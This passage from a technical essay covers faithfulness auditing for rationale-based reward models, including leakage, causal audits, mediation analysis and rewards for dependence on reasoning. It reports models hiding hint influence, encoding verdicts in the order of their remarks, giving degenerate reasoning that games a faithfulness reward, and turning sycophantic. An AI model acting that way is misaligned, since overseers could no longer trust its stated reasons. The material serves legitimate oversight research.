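Leakage gets worse when a necessary concept is missing. In another experiment, the label depended on three independent concepts, but Mahinpei and colleagues provided only two. The true values of those two allow an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concepts must have carried information about the third.

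Accuracy does not reveal the problem. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two models that predicted every concept and label correctly on simple synthetic images. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should have made no difference. One model's accuracy stayed the same, while that of the other, which had been trained with a tenth as much weight on concept labels, fell by 67.4 percentage points. The second model's concept predictions were on the correct side of the threshold, but their exact values carried other information that its label predictions depended on.

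Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes of leakage: weak supervision of the concepts, representations with more capacity than the concepts need, missing concepts, and a final predictor too simple for the task. At least the first two apply to a rationale trained on preference labels, since nothing supervises its reasons and free text has far more capacity than they need. The third often applies too, because few rationales mention everything that influenced the raters.

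*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the objective, which requires each variable to predict its concept but allows it to contain anything else, in the worst case the entire input. The paper adds a penalty that makes each variable predictable from its concept alone. An equivalent penalty for rationales would need an independent record of the reasons each rationale should give, which preference datasets don't contain.

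The definition of leakage does carry over to text. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the information about the label that the learned concepts contain beyond their plain yes-or-no values. For a rationale, let $R$ stand for the reasons a reader would take from the text. The text determines the reasons, so the corresponding quantity is

$$I(Y; Z \mid R) = H(Y \mid R) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

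The writer that opens with clarity when it favours A and with accuracy when it favours B leaks 0.193 nats of information about the label through the order of its remarks. Its stated reasons alone leave the label at even odds, or 0.693 nats of uncertainty, and the order reduces this to 0.500 nats. To measure this leak in real rationales, someone would first have to extract the reasons without losing any or adding new ones.

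Using discrete words instead of probabilities may reduce leakage, but it doesn't rule it out. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that yes-or-no concepts leak less than probabilities but still leak. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the data than expected. A paragraph can take far more distinct values than a few such concepts, so it could leak more.

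### Is some leakage necessary?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to them will be inaccurate. With 22 concepts for identifying bird species, a model without leakage reached 47.6 per cent accuracy, while one with 500 additional unlabelled variables reached 73.3 per cent.

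The more accurate model still used the concepts much as the other did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most heavily weighted variables in the two models, and an average of 4.31 were the same. Two models without leakage that differed only in their random seed shared 4.45. The overlap of 4.31 required an extra training term that rewards correct predictions when the true concepts replace the predicted ones; without it, the overlap was only 2.01.

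The argument applies to preferences too, because no short rationale captures everything that makes an advertisement charming. A scorer that reads only the rationale must therefore lose accuracy or receive unstated information through the wording. An explicit direct path from the advertisement to the scorer may be better, because an auditor then at least knows where the unstated information travels. But the extra training term needs true concept labels, and a preference dataset does not record the true reasons behind each preference.

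Parisini and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about the evidence from corrections. Models that are supplied with true concepts during training can learn to attach extra information about the label to the correct values, so they may respond well to corrections because of leakage. The overlap in weights is separate evidence that does not depend on how the model responds to corrections, but it comes from linear predictors, whose weights are far easier to interpret than a language model's.

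### The cost of not seeing the responses

Suppose the writer's rationale contains the false claim that Response A never offers a repair. A scorer that also sees the advertisement can find the line "We fix it while you wait" and disregard the claim. A bottlenecked scorer sees only the rationale, so the invented fault lowers A's score as much as a real one would.

Training on likelihood still favours accurate claims on average, because false ones match the labels less often. But the scorer can respond to false claims only by lowering its confidence in every claim. Suppose that, in the many pairs where 80 per cent of raters prefer the advertisement that keeps to the limit, the writer names the wrong advertisement one time in ten. A scorer that could detect these errors would average −0.500 nats. A bottlenecked scorer does best by lowering its confidence from 80 to 74 per cent after every rationale,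 including the correct ones, and averages −0.573 nats.

The bottleneck is meant to make the score depend on the rationale, but it can also increase the reward for false rationales. When a competent scorer sees both advertisements, the writer can get less reward for falsely stating that only A mentions a tyre than for giving the correct reason. Without the advertisements, the scorer may treat the two rationales alike, and the writer then gets the same reward for both.

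This matters most when developers use the reward model to train another model, which will learn to produce whatever scores well. If the rationale describes a 71-character advertisement as "58 characters, within the limit", perhaps because the response makes that claim and the writer repeats it, the scorer can't check the advertisement to catch the error.

Developers can use a simple program to reject rationales that misquote a response or misstate its length, without showing the scorer the responses. They should not train the program on the preference labels, because its decisions could then become another way to signal the verdict. Such checks suit character limits, calculations and code, where a bottleneck may be worth its drawbacks. They cannot establish whether Response B is friendly or merely gushing, so the scorer would have to rely on the rationale for that judgment.

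## Testing whether the score depends on the rationale, and rewarding that dependence

Without a bottleneck, a scorer receives both the responses and the rationale, so it can produce the same scores whether or not it uses the rationale. To find out whether it does, an auditor has to change the rationale or the responses and compare the scores.

The easiest way to vary the rationale is to sample several for the same two bicycle advertisements. If the scores differ, the scorer relies on the text, because nothing else varied. If they agree, the auditor learns almost nothing, because at the optimum of the Jensen bound an unrestricted scorer gives the same score with every sampled rationale, whether it follows the reasons, ignores them or copies a stated verdict such as "A, 80% sure". Resampling therefore becomes less informative as training approaches the optimum.

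Better tests use text the writer would be unlikely to produce for that input. Likelihood training doesn't determine how the scorer responds to such text, so the results apply only to the scorer under test, not to every model trained with the same objective.

### An audit in six steps

Suppose the rationale is "Response B runs to 71 characters, over the limit of 60. Response A has 36 and keeps to it. Response A is better." In each test, the auditor records $L(x, z) = r_A - r_B$, the log-odds the scorer gives A.

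1. Score the responses without a rationale. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, put three dots in place of a model's reasoning, and an auditor can do the same. If the preference stays the same, the scorer probably ignores the rationale for this pair. If it changes, the cause could be the reasons, a stated verdict, a code or the odd format, so this test misses answer leakage and encoded shortcuts.
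2. Swap in another item's rationale, for example one about two cake recipes that ends with a verdict for Response B. Remarks about cake have no bearing on the advertisements, so a scorer that moves towards B is copying the verdict. If it still moves towards B after the auditor deletes that verdict, the wording or order probably encodes it. The swap reveals little about reasons, because a sensible scorer would disregard irrelevant ones.
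3. Reverse one stated reason. The auditor changes "71 characters, over the limit" to "51 characters, within the limit" and leaves the rest alone. If the preference barely moves, the scorer does not depend on that reason. This test misses verdict-first rationales, because a scorer can rely on reasons that the writer chose only to defend its verdict.
4. Delete the verdict but keep the reasons. A large drop in the preference is a sign of answer leakage. The test misses any verdict that survives in the tone or order of the remaining text.
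5. Change the response but keep the rationale. The auditor shortens Response B to 51 characters and keeps the text that faults it for having 71. Any change in the score must come through the direct path. No change is ambiguous, because the scorer may depend on the text alone or may have missed the edit. The test also misses leakage and codes within the text.
6. Score after each prefix, meaning the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. If the preference reaches its final value after the opening words, the scorer doesn't need the rest, which often happens when a rationale opens with its verdict. The test misses a verdict that the writer settled early but stated last.

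*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) points out that the text before a sudden jump in the prefix score may already be enough for a model to work out the answer, so the jump may not mark the decisive step.

Every edit also needs a control. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, changes one fact in each of 250 legal and financial cases so that the correct decision changes, and makes another edit that should not change the decision. A proof assistant checked both kinds of edit. According to the paper, such tests measure sensitivity to facts and do not directly identify a model's internal reasoning.

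An auditor can verify a character count this way, but not a claim that an advertisement is charming. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore has people decide whether each edit should change a judge's verdict, without telling them which text was edited. In the first batch of 46 items, people reached a majority for either direction on only 67.4 per cent. An auditor who assumed that every edit mattered would have blamed judges for ignoring edits whose effect people could not agree on.

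### One audit with invented numbers

The table shows invented results for the bicycle advertisements.

| What the scorer receives | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Original advertisements and rationale | 2.2 | 90% |
| Paraphrased rationale (control) | 2.3 | 91% |
| No rationale | 1.0 | 73% |
| Cake rationale that favours A | 1.9 | 87% |
| Cake rationale that favours B | 0.1 | 52% |
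| Count reversed to "51, within the limit" | 2.1 | 89% |
| Verdict deleted | 1.2 | 77% |
| Response B shortened, rationale unchanged | 1.7 | 85% |
| First sentence of the rationale only | 1.1 | 75% |

The rationale adds 1.2 to the log-odds of A, and removing its last sentence eliminates 1.0 of that. Reversing the count has no more effect than a paraphrase. The cake rationales move the score almost as far as the real one, in the direction of their verdicts. The scorer therefore relies on the rationale mainly by copying its verdict, so the rationale is not causally faithful. On its own, the test without a rationale would have shown that the scorer relies on the rationale, but not why.

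A real audit would repeat these tests on many pairs, because a scorer may count for one pair and copy for the next. LatentRM's published score gaps don't show whether its scorer uses the evaluation or bypasses it, but the same tests could.

### Direct and mediated effects

Mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference, measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, here the rationale. Let $x'$ be the input with Response B shortened to 51 characters, and let $z'$ be the rationale that the writer produces for it. The total, direct and mediated effects of the change are

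$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x', z') - L(x, z)\big]$$

$$\text{DE} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x', z) - L(x, z)\big]$$

$$\text{ME} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x, z') - L(x, z)\big]$$

To measure the direct effect, an auditor changes the response and keeps the old rationale, as in the fifth step of the audit. To measure the mediated effect, the auditor keeps the old response and supplies the new rationale. In medicine, researchers usually have to infer such mixed cases, because no patient can receive one treatment and show the body's reaction to another. A scorer accepts any pairing of input and rationale, so an auditor can measure every term.

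In the invented audit, suppose the new rationale is that both advertisements keep to the limit and that B is livelier and better. Let $L(x', z')$ be −0.7 and $L(x, z')$ be 0.0. The total effect is then −2.9, the direct effect −0.5 and the mediated effect −2.2. The direct and mediated effects add up to −2.7. The remaining −0.2 is an interaction, which arises because the scorer responds differently to the new text once the advertisement agrees with it.

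Some researchers count the interaction as part of the mediated effect. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) defines the mediated effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which is −2.4 here. The direct and mediated effects then add up to the total by definition, so the paper warns that this agreement is not evidence that the estimates are correct. It credits the idea of a direct effect to Robins and Greenland and its formal version to Pearl.

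In this example, about three quarters of the total effect passes through the rationale, but the scorer mostly copies the verdict. A large mediated effect therefore shows that the score relies on the rationale, but does not show that the rationale is causally faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects in question-answering models. They added hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is…" to multiple-choice questions, always naming an option the model had not chosen. Even when the model's reasoning did not mention the hint, supplying that reasoning with the original, unhinted question changed the probability of the hinted answer. This mediated effect differed reliably from zero for all three smaller models on all three datasets. When the hint was in metadata that gave the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger.

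Zaman and Srivastava conclude that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, since it may be an incomplete account of a real influence. That is possible, but it is less reassuring to an auditor, because if an expert's name changes the score through a rationale that never mentions the expert, a reader cannot identify the cause. Some of the texts classed as not mentioning the hint may also have mentioned it, since the model that checked for mentions found only 31 per cent of them.

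### Interventions on judges

Published interventions on judges mostly alter the judge's input, not the rationale given to a separate scorer. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested language models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the medical record so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer held. The most responsive of the ordinary language-model systems reversed its decision in only 65.0 per cent of valid cases, and another system, LLMMatch, in 48.9 per cent.

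Some of these unchanged decisions may have been correct, if the record contained other grounds for rejection. But then the stated reasons were incomplete, and someone who addressed them would still have been rejected.

Tapwal and colleagues used five small open models as judges of two summaries with equivalent content, and changed the labels shown beside the summaries. The judges chose under false labels and then saw the true ones. Ordinary judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 22 per cent for judges that had to lock their evidence first. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

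The paper also reports that explanations shifted by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the labels changed but the verdict did not. By the paper's formula, the explanations' numerical representations would then point in broadly opposite directions, which is hard to believe for texts about the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Either way, the experiment shows what influenced the explanations but not whether the verdicts depended on them.

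Mukherjee and Sitaram obtained their altered activations by swapping the order of the two answers. An auditor could use the same swap to get reversed rationales without writing them by hand. With the advertisements swapped, the writer would fault "Response A" for its 71 characters, and the auditor could then give that rationale to the scorer with the advertisements in their original order.

### Two numbers for tracking dependence

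A full audit takes many tests, so developers who want to track or reward dependence during training need simpler measures. Qinan Yu, Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues propose two in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026).

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) uses truncation. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a model gives to its final answer after the question and the first $k$ tokens of its reasoning, and let $p_T$ be the probability after all $T$ tokens. Then

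$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the final answer or anything else. CIR is zero if cutting the reasoning short never changes the probability of the final answer.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) uses an outside model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The researchers delete exact copies of the answer from the reasoning, then have the model follow what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if both runs produce the same answer and 0 otherwise. As printed, the formula would also give 1 if neither run produced an answer, but the paper reports near-zero scores for vague text, which suggests that it doesn't count those cases.

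SR and CIR measure different properties. A clear argument that the model ignores can have a high SR and a low CIR, while an obscure text that determines the answer can have the reverse. SR is also lenient, as its designers acknowledge, because the reader may reach the answer even when the reasoning leaves out necessary steps.

### Forty puzzles under outcome-only training

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 kinds of puzzle, including small sudokus, matrix operations and geometry. Each kind had its own training run, with 20,000 examples and a reward only for the final answer. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 and SR on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 of them, so the answers there hardly depended on the written reasoning.

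In an extreme case, by the end of training on a logic puzzle, another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, gave its reasoning as "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

Training that improved accuracy did not reliably increase dependence on the rationale. Across the puzzles, gains in accuracy correlated only weakly with gains in CIR (0.17, not statistically significant) but more strongly with gains in SR (0.57). Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On hard mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Outcome-only training can therefore strengthen dependence when a model needs the reasoning steps to solve the problem.

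The runs without written reasoning support this explanation. They lost little accuracy where both measures had ended below 0.15, but trailed the reasoning models by an average of 18 points where either had ended high.

### Expert traces and added rewards

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues first tried to remedy this by training the small model to imitate an expert before reinforcement learning. They chose eight puzzles on which both measures had collapsed and had OpenAI's o3-mini write worked solutions. They trained the small model to reproduce the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers, and then applied reinforcement learning as before. The table gives approximate values at the end of training.

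| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose with more traces, from about 0.3 to between 0.5 and 0.63. A plausible reason is that the original model produced useful reasoning too rarely for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. Puzzles' initial and final scores were correlated (0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR), which fits this explanation.

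The other remedy needs no expert. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR}$$

To save computation, the researchers calculated the CIR reward from only ten truncation points. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. A model might raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also repeated the test with paraphrases of the question deleted, and SR still improved. The added rewards did not reliably help where the untrained model almost never succeeded.

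These results come from small models that solve puzzles with one correct answer and use the same network to reason and to answer. A reward model may have a separate scorer, and its labels reflect disagreement among raters. The experiments show that outcome-only training can weaken the answer's dependence on the reasoning and that developers can reverse the decline, but they don't show how large either effect would be in a reward model.

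### A verdict in the last word

CIR can give a high score to text that contains no reasoning. Suppose a rationale about the advertisements is filler until its last token, which states the verdict. The scorer gives A a probability of 0.5 at the first nine of ten truncation points and 0.99 at the tenth.

With $H(p)$ for the entropy in bits of a two-outcome distribution, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(p) + H(q)\big]$$

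For $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.99$, this is $0.819 - (1 + 0.081)/2$, or 0.279 bits. Nine prefixes each contribute that much and the tenth contributes nothing, so CIR is $9 \times 0.279 / 10$, or about 0.25 bits.

Now suppose the rationale counts the characters, compares the count with the limit and strengthens the case for A evenly. The probability rises by 0.049 at each point, from 0.549 to 0.99. The ten divergences are 0.242, 0.207, 0.175, 0.144, 0.114, 0.087, 0.060, 0.036, 0.014 and 0, which gives a CIR of about 0.11 bits, less than half the filler's score.

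| Rationale | Probability of A at the ten prefixes | CIR (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| States the verdict at once, then gives filler | 0.99 throughout | 0 |
| Builds the case evenly | 0.549 rising to 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Gives filler, then states the verdict | 0.5 nine times, then 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Argues for B, then declares A better | 0.2 nine times, then 0.99 | 0.52 |

The text that argues for the wrong response and then contradicts itself gets the best result. Measuring at every token instead of ten points would not help, because the filler would still keep the probability at 0.5 until the end.

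*CRoS* supports this experimentally. It inserted one sentence that revealed the answer into a model's reasoning and varied only that sentence's position. A truncation measure similar to CIR ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on the position.

In a suggestive example from the original study, a model trained with the CIR reward had to find the fewest swaps that would make a binary string alternate. It wrote two lists of about twenty numbers each, with no derivation, and ended with "The answer is: 557." The paper includes many better examples, but the reward does not rule this one out.

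### What happens when developers reward dependence

*CRoS* compared several rewards for training Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle, and tested the results on five other kinds. The paper's own reward, also called CRoS, measures how much shuffling the lines of the reasoning lowers the probability of the original answer, according to a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Among correct answers, those with the largest drop receive the most extra reward.

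The table gives accuracy on the unseen puzzles, how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer, and a sycophancy score (lower is better).

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Hints acknowledged (%) | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 20.2 | 0.106 |
| Answer reward only | 41.8 | 18.8 | 0.139 |
| Answer reward and CIR | 34.2 | 10.7 | 0.191 |
| Answer reward and SR | 43.8 | 13.3 | 0.106 |
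| Answer reward and CRoS | 46.8 | 34.0 | 0.218 |

Reasoning averaged 316 tokens with the CIR reward, compared with 1,890 with the answer reward alone, and 31 per cent of its steps were informative, compared with 52 per cent. But on new examples of the training puzzles, the CIR-trained model was only 2 points less accurate. This may be why the original study, which tested models on the puzzles they had trained on, found no loss of accuracy. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing reward, so an independent replication would be valuable.

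Rewarding sensitivity to errors has a different side effect, a drop in self-correction. When the researchers inserted mistakes and rewarded changes in the answer, the share of texts with self-correction fell from 18 to 12 per cent. A model that corrects a mistake receives less of this reward than one that repeats it.

Shuffling a rationale's lines would expose the late verdict, because "Response A is better" means the same in any position. But this reward suits derivations, where each step depends on the previous one, better than lists of criteria. A rationale can criticise Response B's length before its tone, or the reverse, and a faithful scorer should respond the same way to both versions. The reward would even favour a writer that signals its verdict by whether it discusses clarity or accuracy first, if the scorer had learned that code. The frozen model in CRoS gives some protection because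 it was not trained with the writer.

### Checking the content as well

Rewarding dependence rewards any text that changes the score, so the method also needs to check that the change comes from reasons. *Why2Speak* (2026) trains models to decide whether to act or abstain. It gives a correct decision a reward of 1, or 1.3 if the full reasoning leads to a different decision than a truncated version does. Filler that states the correct decision only at the end could therefore earn 1.3. *Why2Speak* also compares reasoning with neutral filler, but only for evaluation.

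*RFEval* (2026) treats causal influence as necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning, and also requires the reasoning and the answer to take a consistent position. This would exclude text that argues for B and then declares A better. Filler takes no position, so detecting it requires testing whether the text gives any reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares a critique's claims with points from human feedback and gives a critique with no matching claims a score of zero.

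Even with such a check added to CIR, a rationale can pass when the scorer ignores the content that was checked. Suppose the rationale gives a correct count and then the verdict, and the scorer copies the verdict without using the count. The verdict makes CIR high and the count passes the content check, so the rationale would pass even SR and CIR together. A developer has to measure dependence on the same part of the text that passes the content check, for example by deleting the verdict before calculating CIR. In the invented audit, the rationale without its verdict raises the probability of A only from 73 to 77 per cent, which would leave little dependence to reward.

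Another safeguard is to edit one step and let the model write the rest again, as in the earlier check on whether a verdict follows from its count. *LIFT* (2025) scores the result as

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the original answer, $r$ the original reasoning and $r^{(i)}$ the version rewritten from step $i$. A score of 0.69 means the original answer became half as likely. If the writer's answer is already fixed as A, replacing a line of filler will probably lead to the same verdict, so $s_i$ will be near zero. Editing a count that the writer uses should raise $s_i$. The test therefore distinguishes working that leads to the verdict from text that only precedes it. It can't show by itself whether the scorer's output depends on the count or only on the new verdict.

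### Edited rationales and credulous scorers

Rewarding the writer changes the rationales it produces, but how much a rationale affects the score depends on the scorer. A developer could therefore also train the scorer on edited rationales, penalising it if its preference for A does not fall when "71, over the limit" is changed to "51, within the limit", and if a paraphrase changes that preference.

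But Response B still has 71 characters, so a scorer that can count should reject the edited claim, and the training would penalise it for doing so. The scorer would learn to favour the rationale over the advertisement, which carries the same risk from invented faults as a bottleneck does. The *CRoS* results suggest that this risk is real. The model trained for greater dependence acknowledged hints most often, but it was also the most sycophantic in the comparison and refused unanswerable questions less often than the untrained model.

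Editing the advertisement and the rationale together avoids the false claim. If both now give 51 characters, the preference for A should weaken. But the scorer can learn to make that change from the advertisement alone, so the example no longer trains it to use the rationale.

Deleting the sentence about the count may be a better compromise. The remaining text is true, and a scorer that could not have counted without the rationale should become less confident. The developer should not require any drop in confidence on pairs that the scorer can easily judge without the rationale. To separate the two groups, the developer needs a second scorer trained on the same labels without rationales. Rewarding dependence makes most sense on the pairs this second scorer predicts poorly, because the rationale can add information there.
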